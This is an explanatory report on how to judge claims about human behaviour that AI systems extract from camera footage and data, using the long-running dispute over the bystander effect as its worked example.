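# Judging findings about human behaviour that AI systems extract from footage and observational data

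## How AI systems turn recordings into claims about behaviour

Researchers, police departments and companies now use artificial intelligence to study what people do. AI systems count pedestrians in street-camera film, label events in police body-camera video and search large datasets for patterns, and some of the results reach the public as findings about human behaviour. Here, an "AI-extracted finding" is a general claim about human behaviour for which an AI system did most of the coding, analysis or discovery. Coding means using fixed rules to turn recorded behaviour into categories or numbers, such as marking each person in a clip as helping or not helping. A person or a machine can do it. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda for the field, predicts that these tools will widen what social scientists can study, and warns that the growing volume of results already overloads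 the systems that sort good work from bad.

Suppose an AI system analyses 100,000 clips from city street cameras. It counts the people in each clip, marks whether anyone helped when a quarrel broke out, and looks for a relationship between the two. It then reports that larger crowds make people more willing to help. This study is invented, but each part resembles something researchers have already done, and its conclusion bears on a real dispute about bystanders, the people present at an incident who were not originally involved in it. Experiments since the late 1960s have supported the bystander effect, the claim that a person is less likely to help when others are present than when alone. But *Intervention Is the Norm in Real-Life Public Conflicts* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) found that someone stepped in at nine of ten street conflicts, using camera footage that people, not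 AI, had coded.

### From the event to the sentence

It takes six steps to get from a quarrel on a pavement to a general claim about people, and an error at any step carries into the later ones.

| Step | In the 100,000-clip study | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens | Two people argue outside a bar while others stand by | Quarrels on busy streets may differ from quarrels on empty ones |
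| A camera records it | A street camera films part of the scene | The camera misses speech, dark corners and anyone out of shot |
| Someone keeps the clip | An operator saves it | Operators save dramatic incidents and let the rest lapse |
| A system codes it | Software counts people and marks helping | It misses a quiet word, or takes a friend joining the fight for a helper |
| A model relates the codes | An analysis compares small crowds with large ones | Crowd size and helping may vary together because of something else |
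| A sentence generalises | A report announces what crowds do to people | The sentence covers people, places and motives that the clips do not |

Records that were discarded or never made are easy to overlook because nothing in the finished dataset marks their absence. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* reports that most police departments discard body-camera recordings after 90 days unless they bear on an investigation. Police case files also leave out conflicts that bystanders settled before the police took notice, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019), so an archive built on them would hold too few cases where helping worked. This is selection bias, which means that the cases in the data differ systematically from the cases the claim is about.

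Before an AI model can code a video, someone must decide whether to give it a transcript of the speech, a few still frames, or the video with its sound. In *What Does the Model See?*, Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026) tested six models on 1,653 videos that people had already coded for categories such as conflict, hate and sarcasm. For each model, they kept the instructions the same and changed only the input. No type of input worked best in every case. Even with the input on which each model agreed most with the human coders, 45% of the estimates of a category's prevalence differed from the human figure by more than ten percentage points.

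Better coding did not reliably lead to better statistical results either. Pipal and colleagues also ran regressions, which estimate how much one variable changes with another, and the best-scoring input came closest to the result from human codes in only 17 of 42 comparisons. Where the errors occur matters as well as how many there are. If software misses helpers mainly in dense crowds, where bodies block the view, a few errors are enough to bias the estimated relation between crowd size and helping.

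The last step can go wrong even without AI. CityLab's *Surveillance Cameras Debunk the Bystander Effect* (2019) correctly reported from the 2019 camera study that the chance of at least one person stepping in rose with the number of bystanders. But its photo caption described people on busy streets as "more willing to intervene", which is a different claim. Philpot explained in Lancaster University's *Bystanders will intervene to help victims of aggressive public disputes* that more people may lower each individual's likelihood of helping and still provide a larger pool of possible helpers.

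### Detectors, vision-language models and agents

Software can take over the coding and relating steps in several ways. The simplest is a detector, which finds each person in a frame and outputs a list of positions. It is often paired with a tracker, which links each person's positions across frames into a path. Liebst, Bernasco and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Social Distancing Compliance and Public Place Crowding*, ran a detector on 56,429 still frames from 49 municipal cameras in Amsterdam to measure how often pedestrians came within 1.5 metres of each other during the COVID-19 pandemic. The detector registered 539,127 people, and its counts of close encounters agreed well with those of trained human coders on a subset of frames.

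People's positions don't fully show what they are doing or how they are related. Two people a metre apart may be strangers or members of one household, who were exempt from the distancing rules, and a man bending over another may be helping him or robbing him. In one of the experiments on a university campus in *Invisible walls* (Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues, 2026), software traced pedestrians' paths with an average mapping error of about 15 centimetres, while people watched the film and coded whether each pedestrian walked between two actors or around them.

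A vision-language model can attempt that second job. It takes in images, and often sound, together with a written question, and returns text. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that the police department in Rochester, New York, is introducing in stages and does not yet use daily. The software cuts each body-camera recording into 30-second windows. For each window, the model writes a description, a transcript and a label on a scale from "Boring" to "Must absolutely watch". When an officer types a question, the system searches these records for the windows most likely to be relevant. It must then run the model again on those windows, this time with the officer's question, before it can cite them.

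*EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real police video that people had labelled second by second, and even strong models struggled to recognise a drawn weapon. Princeton Engineering reports that the best of the twelve models identified what was happening in a one-minute clip about 77% of the time. The models it names, including GPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came out in 2025 or earlier, so the figure is a better guide to how hard the footage is than to what the newest systems can do.

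An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task of many steps, such as a whole data analysis. Brookings' *The train has left the station* describes how political scientists used one to produce, in under an hour, a twenty-page summary of how companies responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with statistics, charts and replication files. The researchers chose the question themselves. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026), an agent makes that choice too. A Generator agent proposes a hypothesis, for example that counterarguments with citations change more minds. An Experimenter agent then decides which features to extract and which statistical tests to run, runs them and returns the result, which the Generator uses to revise the hypothesis.

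The 100,000-clip study would probably combine all of these, using a detector to count people, a vision-language model to recognise helping and an agent to choose the comparison. Each extra comparison the agent tries makes it more likely that one will look striking by chance.

### Four strengths of claim

The statement that larger crowds make people more willing to help contains several claims. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis into description, prediction and causal inference. Generalising beyond the data is a separate matter, which this report counts as a fourth strength of claim.

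A descriptive claim, such as "someone helped in 70% of the clips", summarises the data. It can be wrong if the coding is wrong, but it doesn't depend on a theory of why people help.

A predictive claim uses one thing to forecast another, such as that someone will probably help when twelve people are in shot. It rests on an association, which means that the two things vary together, so knowing one helps to predict the other. In Amsterdam, each additional ten people in the frame went with a rise of about nine percentage points in the chance that a given pedestrian was too close to someone. That is enough for forecasting, but it does not establish what would happen if somebody changed the size of the crowd. In a medical example from Hernán and colleagues, an earlier hospital stay helps to predict which heart patients will die, but that does not mean that refusing to admit patients would save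 them.

A causal claim about bystanders means that the same incident would have been more likely to bring help if more people had been present. It is easy for a report to move from describing footage to making such a claim. *Detection, Retrieval, and Explanation Unified* (2025) presents a system that extracts who-did-what relations from videos of violence. In its case study, a physical fight in an alley had no noticeable bystanders, other retrieved entries described arguments that turned into punching, and the paper declares the "impact of bystander presence" confirmed. But people who intend to fight may choose places with nobody around, which would produce the same footage.

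Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove a general version of this point. Crowds might embolden bystanders, or they might have no such effect and something else about busy streets might produce identical film. Any estimate computed from the film would behave identically in both cases, so it cannot converge on the right answer in each. More clips of the same kind or a more capable AI would not help. Telling the cases apart requires different information, or an assumption that somebody states and defends.

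A randomised experiment assigns people to conditions by chance, so researchers can estimate the average effect without knowing everything else that influences the outcome. Companies do this with A/B tests, which show different versions of something to randomly chosen groups. Sengupta and colleagues ran one with a large consumer brand to test hypotheses their agents had produced about what gets people to fill in a sign-up form, and measured an effect of +344%.

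*Invisible walls* is partly an experiment and partly an observational study. The actors switched between talking and standing in silence every few minutes, so the researchers controlled which of the two a passer-by met. The schedule was balanced rather than random, but it supports a causal reading fairly well. The study also found that pedestrians more often walked between the actors when somebody else had done so in the previous five seconds, which the researchers did not control. The analysis adjusts for crowding, the date and the ten-minute stretch of the hour, because class schedules send students out in waves. However, people who walk close together may also share a hurry or a destination, which weakens the case for imitation.

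A general claim applies a result to people, places or times outside the data. Liebst and colleagues caution that their result may not hold indoors, in rural areas or in cultures with other norms of distance. Even within one institution, a pattern can hold at one time but not another. Earlier automated methods identified the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" as typical of Republican speakers in the US Congress, but Sengupta and colleagues show that its use depends on which party holds the majority, and that the pattern reverses in other sessions.

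### Reading the numbers

Studies of helping often report odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If someone helps in 80 of 100 crowded clips, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. If someone helps in 60 of 100 quiet clips, they are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is 4 divided by 1.5, or about 2.7, where 1 would mean no association. Help is only a third more likely in the crowded clips (80% against 60%), not 2.7 times as likely. Terwilliger and colleagues make this mistake in a published paper. They report an odds ratio of 0.34 when their actors looked at each other instead of at their phones, and describe pedestrians as a third as likely to walk between them. The odds fell to about a third, but a drop in probability from 50% to 25% would give almost the same ratio.

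A confidence interval shows how much an estimate might vary from one sample to the next. A 95% interval comes from a method that produces intervals containing the true value in about 95 samples out of 100. In the Rochester project, two trained annotators judged the same 500 windows without seeing the software's labels. Annotator A found 44% of the 332 "Boring" windows worth reviewing, with an interval from 39% to 50%. Annotator B found 60% of the 15 "Must absolutely watch" windows worth reviewing, with a much wider interval, from 36% to 80%, because there were so few windows. With 100,000 clips, an estimate that someone helped in 70% of them would have a margin of only about 0.3 percentage points either way. But the calculation assumes that the codes are correct and the clips are a fair sample, so the interval would not reflect a coding error of ten points, which Pipal and colleagues found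 to be common.

Coding errors can be described by sensitivity, the share of real cases that a measure detects, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. If any Rochester label above "Boring" counts as a flag, the software flagged 131 of the 278 windows that Annotator A wanted reviewed, a sensitivity of 47%. It left 185 of the other 222 windows unflagged, a specificity of 83%. Both figures depend on whose judgement is treated as correct. Annotator B thought only 59 of the 500 windows were worth reviewing, and by that standard the same labels have a sensitivity of just under 60% and a specificity of about 70%.

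How sensitive a system needs to be depends on what it is used for. University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* reports that language models could help reviewers find over half of the undocumented stops in New York police recordings while viewing a quarter of the footage. That saves an auditor time, but a researcher who wanted to know how often such stops happen would still have to estimate how many the software had missed.

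## What bystander experiments and camera studies found

### The Genovese case

Research on bystanders grew quickly after Winston Moseley murdered Kitty Genovese near her home in Queens, New York, early on 13 March 1964. Two weeks later, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that 38 people (37 in the headline) had watched for more than half an hour and that none of them had telephoned the police during the attack. Psychology textbooks used the story to teach how being in a group affects people.

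Much of the story was wrong. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, checked it against the trial transcripts, other legal documents and the work of a local historian. Five residents of the surrounding apartments testified at the trial. Three had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none of the three reported seeing a stabbing. One shouted and scared Moseley off, and Genovese then got up and walked unsteadily round the corner, out of their sight. Moseley's second, fatal attack took place in a stairwell that none of the trial witnesses could see. Residents have since claimed that people called the police after the first attack, though they were recalling it decades later.

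Correcting the newspaper's account doesn't clear every witness. An assistant district attorney at the time believed that many people had heard the screams, perhaps more than 38, and described the conduct of two witnesses as "horrible". The newspaper's errors also don't undermine the later experiments, as Manning and colleagues point out. One murder could not have shown how people generally behave around others, even if the newspaper had reported every detail correctly.

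The story also conflated two quantities that matter throughout the later dispute. The individual helping rate is the chance that a given bystander helps. The situational helping rate is the chance that at least one bystander at an incident helps. The *Times* described a situational failure, in which nobody helped, but the psychologists who took up the case measured whether individuals helped.

### Experiments on the bystander effect

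Darley and Latané (1968, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*) suspected that each of Genovese's neighbours had done less because each knew that others were watching. They recruited 72 students, 59 of them women, for what they described as an anonymous discussion of college life. Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, and the other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he grew loud and incoherent, begged for help, made choking sounds and went quiet. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out whether anyone else had gone for help.

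The researchers varied the number of voices so that some students believed only they could hear the victim, and others believed one or four more people were listening. They timed how long each student took to leave the room and ended the session after six minutes.

| What the student believed | Students | Reported the seizure before the victim's microphone cut out | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
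| Nobody else was listening | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One other person was listening | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four other people were listening | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who felt alone with the victim reported the seizure eventually. Among those who believed four others were listening, 62% ever did.

The groups were small: the 85% is 11 students out of 13 and the 31% is 4 out of 13, which gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 58% to 96% and 13% to 58%. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the other listeners made a difference, but the groups were too small to show precisely how large it was.

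The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did. The comparison between groups suggests it had, so people's own accounts of why they did or didn't help may be unreliable.

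Darley and Latané explained the bystander effect as diffusion of responsibility. When several people could help, each feels less duty to act and expects less blame for not acting. *Young Children Show the Bystander Effect in Helping Situations* reports an experiment with five-year-olds that supports this account. The children helped an adult less often when other people who could have helped were present. This effect disappeared when a barrier kept those people from helping, which suggests that being watched was not the cause.

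In 1981 Latané and Nida reviewed the existing bystander experiments. According to Barleben and O'Mahony's textbook chapter *Bystander Effect*, people who were alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons, and the overall helping rates were about 75% for people alone and under 53% for people in groups. Stalder (2008) reanalysed the same data in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* and found that the individual helping rate fell as groups grew, whether or not the bystanders could see or talk to each other. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to −0.53, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Three later studies of requests for help by e-mail or over the internet showed the same pattern.

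Stalder also found a mistake in how the review had averaged its figures on victims. The corrected figures show that when bystanders could not communicate, victims were slightly more likely to get help from a group than from a single bystander (89% against 82%), even though each member of the group was less likely to act.

The largest synthesis is a meta-analysis by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), *The Bystander-Effect*, which statistically pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants in research from the 1960s to 2010. The pooled effect was −0.35, meaning that people helped about a third of a standard deviation less in company than alone. By a common conversion, this equals an odds ratio of about 0.53. If 75% of people would help when alone, about 61% would help in company, a smaller gap than the one in the 1981 review.

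However, the average covers very different situations. The effect was weaker when people perceived the situation as dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and when helping risked physical harm. It was also weaker when all the other bystanders were men, when they were not strangers, and when they were ordinary participants instead of confederates acting on the experimenter's instructions. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, and that others at the scene can physically support anyone who steps in.

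In an earlier experiment by Fischer and three colleagues, participants had the chance to help a woman when a man became violent. The Psychologist reported that when the man was small and thin, 50% of people sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with another supposed participant. When the man was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. Company no longer held people back much when the danger was greater, but people sitting alone were no more willing to help.

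Some later writers have overstated this evidence. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a 2025 study, credits the meta-analysis with demonstrating that the effect "does not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies". Fischer and colleagues claimed only that the effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies and that in some of them the presence of others does not reduce helping. Research on sexual violence doesn't settle the question either. *A Systematic Review Exploring Variables Related to Bystander Intervention in Sexual Violence* covers 17 studies on the presence of other bystanders, which discouraged action in some studies and encouraged it in others.

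Recent theoretical work has focused on milder situations, such as whether to offer a bus seat to someone who might be pregnant. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (Ng and Clifton, 2026) models a witness who worries that somebody will disapprove. If each of *N* people present has a chance *r* of showing disapproval, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*, which rises with the size of the crowd. The witness acts only if the expected pleasure of a good reception outweighs the expected embarrassment of a bad one.

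Suppose that *r* is 15% and that embarrassment hurts twice as much as approval pleases. The witness will then act only if the chance of disapproval is below one in three. That chance is about 28% when *N* is two and 39% when *N* is three, so the same person offers the seat when *N* is two but not when *N* is three. Ng and Clifton compare their model with a new database of 42 experimental and observational studies. A good match would mean that fear of disapproval is enough to produce a bystander effect, though other causes could produce the same curve. Ng and Clifton deliberately leave out dangerous incidents, so the model has little bearing on street fights.

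### The 2019 camera study

For ethical and practical reasons, experimenters can hardly stage a serious assault, and their groups seldom contain more than a handful of people. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019; running title *Intervention Is the Norm in Real-Life Public Conflicts*) used film of real conflicts instead. It found that someone helped in nine of ten incidents.

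City employees who monitored street cameras recorded the footage in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. From 1,225 clips, the researchers kept 219 that met their rules on location, type of incident and picture quality: 63 from Amsterdam, 61 from Cape Town and 95 from Lancaster. The conflicts ranged from animated disagreements to serious violence and lasted a little over three minutes on average.

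Four trained research assistants did the coding. They first identified the two people between whom the conflict had begun. Everyone else at the scene counted as a bystander, including friends of those two. A bystander counted as intervening if he or she did any of the following:

- made a calming gesture or a calming touch
- blocked contact between the two parties
- held, pushed or pulled an aggressor away
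- consoled a victim
- gave practical help to someone who was hurt

To check the coding, a second person independently coded 24 of the clips. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was 0.85 for the number of attentive bystanders and 0.87 for the number of interveners. These are good scores, but 24 clips is a small test, and high agreement only means that the coders applied the rules in the same way. The rules could still miss part of what people mean by help.

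At least one bystander intervened in 199 of the 219 incidents (90.9%). If the clips are a fair sample of such conflicts, the 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 94%. An average of 16.29 bystanders were present and 3.76 intervened, so slightly under a quarter of bystanders intervened.

The situational helping rate also rose with the number of bystanders. After adjustment for the city and the length of the conflict, the odds ratio for each additional bystander was 1.10 (interval 1.03 to 1.18). If the chance of help were 90%, one more bystander would raise it to about 90.8%. Philpot and colleagues report the same association as an odds ratio of 12.72 (interval 1.96 to 82.50) on a different scale. This figure is larger because it compares scenes that differ by two standard deviations, or about 26 people. The estimate is imprecise partly because only 20 clips showed no bystander intervening,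 which leaves few cases to compare with the rest. The researchers acknowledge that their non-experimental design cannot give the strongest evidence of causation.

The researchers found no significant difference between the three cities, although people regard central Cape Town as much less safe than the other two. A further test favoured a model with no differences between cities. But the interval for Amsterdam is consistent with odds of help anywhere from a fifth of Cape Town's to nearly double them. The 219 clips suggest that the rates are similar, but they are too few to establish that the rates are the same.

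The researchers also checked whether their definition of help was too broad. In a random subsample of 85 clips, only one showed consolation as the sole kind of intervention, so excluding consolation would barely change the total. The count also left out some kinds of help. The film had no sound, so coders could not count a bystander who told someone to calm down or threatened to call the police, and they did not count aggressive interventions even though force sometimes stops a fight. An AI system trained on these codes would reproduce these coding choices, and its output might not show them.

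### Why earlier estimates were lower

Philpot and colleagues cite four earlier studies of real violence that found at least one bystander helped in well under 90% of incidents. These studies used either official case files or observers in bars.

| Study | Record | Incidents in which a bystander intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Felson and Steadman (1983) | Official files on reported assaults | 10.8% |
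| Wells and Graham (1999); Parks and colleagues (2013) | Observers in bars | 26.2% to 39.5% |
| Heinskou and Liebst (2017) | Police files on public assaults | 73.8% |
| Philpot and colleagues (2019) | Street-camera film | 90.9% |

Philpot and colleagues argue that files and live observers miss much of what happens in a chaotic fight, so the older figures are probably too low. That is plausible for quick gestures and brief attempts to hold someone back, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the lowest and the second-highest figures both come from case files. Definitions also differed. Felson and Steadman counted attempts to mediate, the bar studies counted acts that calmed the conflict, and the camera study included practical help for someone who was hurt. The mix of incidents differed too, since the camera operators had instructions to record mild disagreements that would seldom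 lead to a police file. None of these figures is the general rate at which bystanders help.

### Friends, danger and injury

A second camera study by the same research group looked at individuals. In *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019) used 81 recordings of assaults in central Copenhagen that came to police attention between 2010 and 2012. Experiments had found that danger weakened or reversed the bystander effect, so the researchers predicted that each person would be more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

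Coding every bystander in a crowd takes a long time, so the researchers used a shortcut from medical research. They coded the people who intervened and a random sample of those who didn't, then weighted the sample to represent everyone who didn't intervene. Four trained student assistants did the coding, recording both calming acts and aggressive ones, such as joining in the fight.

Contrary to the prediction, individuals were less likely to intervene when more bystanders were present, as the classical bystander effect implies. Someone still intervened in 85.0% of the clips. This figure includes people who escalated the fight, so it is not quite comparable with the 90.9% from the three-city study. In the sample, about seven in ten of those who intervened only tried to calm the fight.

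Whether a bystander knew one of the people in the conflict mattered more than how many others were there. The coders usually inferred this from behaviour, such as walking in step, attending to the same things and staying close together, and they checked the police file when they were unsure. An automated system without access to the files would have to infer it from movement alone, and could easily mistake two strangers in a packed queue for friends.

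Experiments also suggest that people are more likely to help members of their own group. Barleben and O'Mahony describe one in which Manchester United supporters saw a jogger fall and apparently hurt himself. They helped more often when he wore a United shirt than when he wore a plain one or the shirt of a rival team, Liverpool. When the researchers had first encouraged them to think of themselves as football fans in general, they helped a man in a Liverpool shirt as readily as one in a United shirt. The effect of other bystanders also seems to depend a good deal on who they are. In another study, women said they would be more likely to intervene when the others present were women and less likely when they were men.

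The researchers returned to film from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster to study how danger affects bystander intervention. They coded aggression second by second, from threatening gestures through punches and shoves to weapons and attacks on a person on the ground, and noted when the first bystander stepped in. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they report that intervention was 19 times more likely when the parties showed aggression than when they showed none. More intense aggression made no further difference, and neither the number of bystanders nor their gender changed the result.

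*A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a 2025 review, summarises this finding as intervention being unrelated to the level of danger. This omits the larger part of the finding, which is that bystanders responded strongly to the start of aggression. Only the intensity of the aggression seemed not to matter.

People who intervened seldom came to serious harm. Discover Society describes an earlier study of street assaults in which just over one in ten of those who tried to calm a fight became targets of aggression. Strangers ran a lower risk than people who knew a victim. According to SPSP, a later study of the three-city film also found that such attacks were rare and usually minor, such as a light push. But these bystanders chose when to step in, and they may have avoided the fights that looked most dangerous. The risk could be higher for people who intervene only because a safety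 campaign urged them to.

People coded behaviour in all of these camera studies. The automatic detector in the Amsterdam research on social distancing did not measure helping.

### How the press reported the result

Many news stories treated the three-city study as a refutation of the bystander effect. New Scientist reported in the headline of *Bystander effect* (2019) that a famous psychology result "could be completely wrong". Science 2.0 said the real world had "debunked" the effect, and CityLab called it largely a myth. *Observing the Bystander Effect* (Dunning, 2020) collects more examples, including a New Atlas headline that began "Disproving the bystander effect". Psychology Today was more careful, saying in its headline only that bystander apathy was not the norm.

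The study could not have disproved the effect, because it did not compare individuals' willingness to help in small and large crowds. Philpot and colleagues write that their research "does not evaluate whether bystanders are less likely to provide help" in company than alone. Philpot repeated the point to Press Herald, which reported that the effect might still hold. But a reporter who read only the abstract could have missed this, because the abstract doesn't mention that the study left the classical finding untested. It opens with that finding about individuals, moves to the new result about incidents and ends with a call for psychology to "change the narrative away from an absence of help".

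The headlines announcing the end of the bystander effect look worse because four of the five researchers behind the three-city study already had another paper in press that had found the effect in camera footage. A journal had accepted this Copenhagen paper on 16 May 2019, before the three-city study appeared online on 3 June and New Scientist published its article on 26 June.

### The case for each side

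The experiments are clearly better evidence than the footage on the causal question. Darley and Latané controlled how many other people each student believed were listening, so differences between busy and quiet streets, or between the people who visit them, can't explain why students in larger groups responded less. Other researchers have found the same pattern in dozens of experiments with adults and small children. It would take a great deal of contrary footage to outweigh this evidence, and the footage from Copenhagen is consistent with it.

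But most of this evidence comes from small groups of strangers and from emergencies that endangered only the victim, or nobody. Using strangers left out friends and acquaintances, who were the most likely to intervene in Copenhagen. In many experiments, the other bystanders were also confederates told to do nothing, and Fischer and colleagues found a smaller effect when the other bystanders were free to react. Estimates from such experiments may exaggerate how much the presence of others discourages people from intervening in a street full of friends and acquaintances.

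The camera studies include the crowds, friendships and danger that laboratory experiments leave out. They also show whether anyone comes to help, which is what matters most to a victim. In conflicts in the centres of these cities, someone usually did. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* goes too far in saying the evidence shows "conclusively" that getting bystanders to intervene is not the main problem in serious emergencies. The footage comes from city centres with many bars and restaurants, and the researchers say they have no comparable data from poorer districts, sports events or university campuses. The rate of intervention also doesn't measure whether help comes early enough or does any good.

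The remaining dispute, narrower than the headlines suggested, is whether the presence of other people makes an individual less willing to step into a violent conflict. The experiments suggest that any such effect is weaker in dangerous situations and may sometimes disappear. The three-city study did not test for this effect, but the Copenhagen study did. The Copenhagen result deserves extra weight because it contradicted the researchers' prediction, although the study was observational and covered a single city.

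## The chance that one person helps and the chance that anyone helps

The experiments and the street cameras seem to disagree partly because researchers used them to measure different things. A claim's target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, specifies the outcome, population and comparison that the claim is about. The methods article *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that every quantitative study should define its estimand in terms that don't depend on any statistical model.

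Darley and Latané estimated the chance that an individual student who overheard a seizure would help (the individual helping rate). Philpot and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one bystander would help in a street conflict (the situational helping rate). The two rates are related by simple probability, but knowing one exactly is not enough to determine the other.

### From one person's chance to the group's

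Let *p*ₙ be the chance that a given bystander helps when *n* bystanders are present. The chance that this person does not help is 1 − *p*ₙ. If the bystanders act independently, so that knowing what one did is no guide to what another did, the chance that none of them helps is 1 − *p*ₙ multiplied by itself *n* times. In every other case somebody helps, so the situational rate is

*P*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*ₙ)^*n*

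Darley and Latané gave this formula in a footnote in 1968. Ng and Clifton still use it, because some experiments record how many individuals helped and others record only how many victims got help.

A larger crowd raises *P* by increasing *n*, but if the bystander effect is real, it also lowers *P* by reducing *p*ₙ. The victim is more likely to get help with *n* bystanders than with one whenever *p*ₙ is greater than 1 − (1 − *p*₁)^(1/*n*). The table compares this break-even rate with what the students did in 1968.

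| Bystanders | Individual rate | Break-even rate | Situational rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | – | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 61.3% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 31.6% | 84% |

Each person's chance of helping fell by almost two-thirds from the smallest group to the largest, a large bystander effect, but the victim's chance of getting help hardly changed.

These groups are hypothetical, since the other listeners were only recordings. Independence is a fair assumption here because the students could not have seen or heard one another react. The small sample is a bigger problem. With five bystanders, the 95% interval for the individual rate (13% to 58%) gives a situational rate anywhere from 50% to 99%. The experiment shows that the two rates can diverge, but it can't establish that the victim's chance of getting help stayed the same.

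The answer also depends on the deadline, which in the table is the moment the victim's microphone cut out. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a victim with one bystander had about a 50% chance of having received help, and a victim with five bystanders had no chance. By the end of the six minutes, the chance was 100% with one bystander and, by the same formula, 99% with five. For someone who is choking, the chance of getting help within 45 seconds may matter most.

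When individual rates are low, it is approximately true that the situational rate rises as long as the average number of helpers, *n* × *p*ₙ, rises. Doubling the crowd therefore leaves the victim worse off only if it cuts each person's chance of helping by more than about half. In the Copenhagen footage, Liebst and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.28 for a difference of two standard deviations in crowd size, or roughly 27 people. At that average slope, going from ten bystanders to twenty lowers each person's odds of intervening by a little under 40%. This drop is too small to cancel the benefit of ten more people, so the Copenhagen result is compatible with the three-city finding that someone was more likely to help in larger crowds.

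### When bystanders can see each other

Latané and Nida concluded in their 1981 review that a victim generally has a better chance of getting help when there is only one witness. Stalder reanalysed their data by group size and separated two kinds of experiment. Under restricted communication, participants know that others are present but can't see or hear how they react, whereas under full communication they can. The table gives the average chance that a victim got help, with the number of estimates behind each average in brackets.

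| Type of group | Alone | 2 people | 3 people | 4 people | 5 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted communication, simulated group | 80% (13) | 87% (10) | 91% (4) | 84% (3) | 93% (5) |
| Full communication, simulated group | 80% (17) | 68% (22) | 63% (6) | 86% (3) | 99% (1) |
| Full communication, real group | 61% (32) | 51% (24) | 49% (4) | – | 58% (4) |

The victim's chance of being helped rose with group size when communication was restricted, with a correlation of 0.34, but the correlations were close to zero under full communication. Different columns come from different experiments, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little.

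Each simulated group contained only one real participant, and the rest were confederates or people the participant believed to be there. Latané and Nida therefore had to calculate the group figures with the formula above, which assumes independence. Only the bottom row shows what real groups did, and it is much less encouraging. If two people had each been as likely to help as someone alone (61%) and had acted independently, they would have helped 85% of victims, but real pairs helped 51%.

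Stalder's conclusion about safety in numbers is mixed. When all group sizes are combined, victims are more likely to get help from a lone bystander than from a group. Using the actual group sizes shows no clear overall trend, and weighting the experiments by number of participants gives groups a slight advantage. The clearest evidence that groups benefit victims comes from experiments that restricted communication between bystanders. Those conditions are closer to neighbours in separate flats than to people on a street, who can watch each other hesitate.

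### What the street-camera averages imply

In the three-city study, an average of 3.76 out of 16.29 bystanders intervened, or about 23%. With those figures, the formula gives a nearly 99% chance that someone helps in an incident, so only about three of the 219 clips should have had no helper. In fact, 20 clips had no helper, which makes the observed rate of helping 90.9%.

One possible reason is that the chance of helping differs from incident to incident. Suppose that every incident has ten bystanders and that 20% of them help on average. If the rate is 20% everywhere, someone helps in 89% of incidents. If it is 35% in half of them and 5% in the other half, the average is still 20%, but someone helps in only 69%, because more of the helpers are at the same incidents. Friendship could easily produce this pattern, because in Copenhagen the odds of intervening were about 20 times higher for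 people who knew someone in the conflict than for strangers. Helping may also cluster because one person who helps prompts others to help.

However, the gap is weaker evidence of clustering than it looks. The 23% is a ratio of two averages, and the number of bystanders varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13. If each bystander has a 23% chance of helping, a victim has a 54% chance of getting help from a crowd of three and is almost certain to get it from a crowd of thirty. If a city had equal numbers of incidents with three and thirty bystanders, the average crowd would be 16.5, but the situational rate would be only 77%. If crowd sizes in the footage followed a gamma or log-normal distribution with the reported average and spread, and bystanders helped independently at the same fixed rate, victims would get help in about 87% or 91% of incidents, respectively. Variation in crowd size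 alone could therefore explain the whole gap.

Other published figures from the study suggest that the individual rate may have fallen as the crowd grew. If it had been 23% in every crowd, with everyone acting independently, each extra bystander would have multiplied the odds of help by at least 1.3. Philpot and colleagues estimated 1.10, with an interval whose upper limit was 1.18. The standard deviation of the number of interveners per clip would also have been about 3.5, but it was 3.0. Clustering would have made it higher than 3.5. Both figures fit a falling rate, although differences between incidents could also have lowered the odds ratio. These are rough calculations from summary statistics, but Philpot and colleagues have released their replication data, so other researchers could check the pattern clip by clip.

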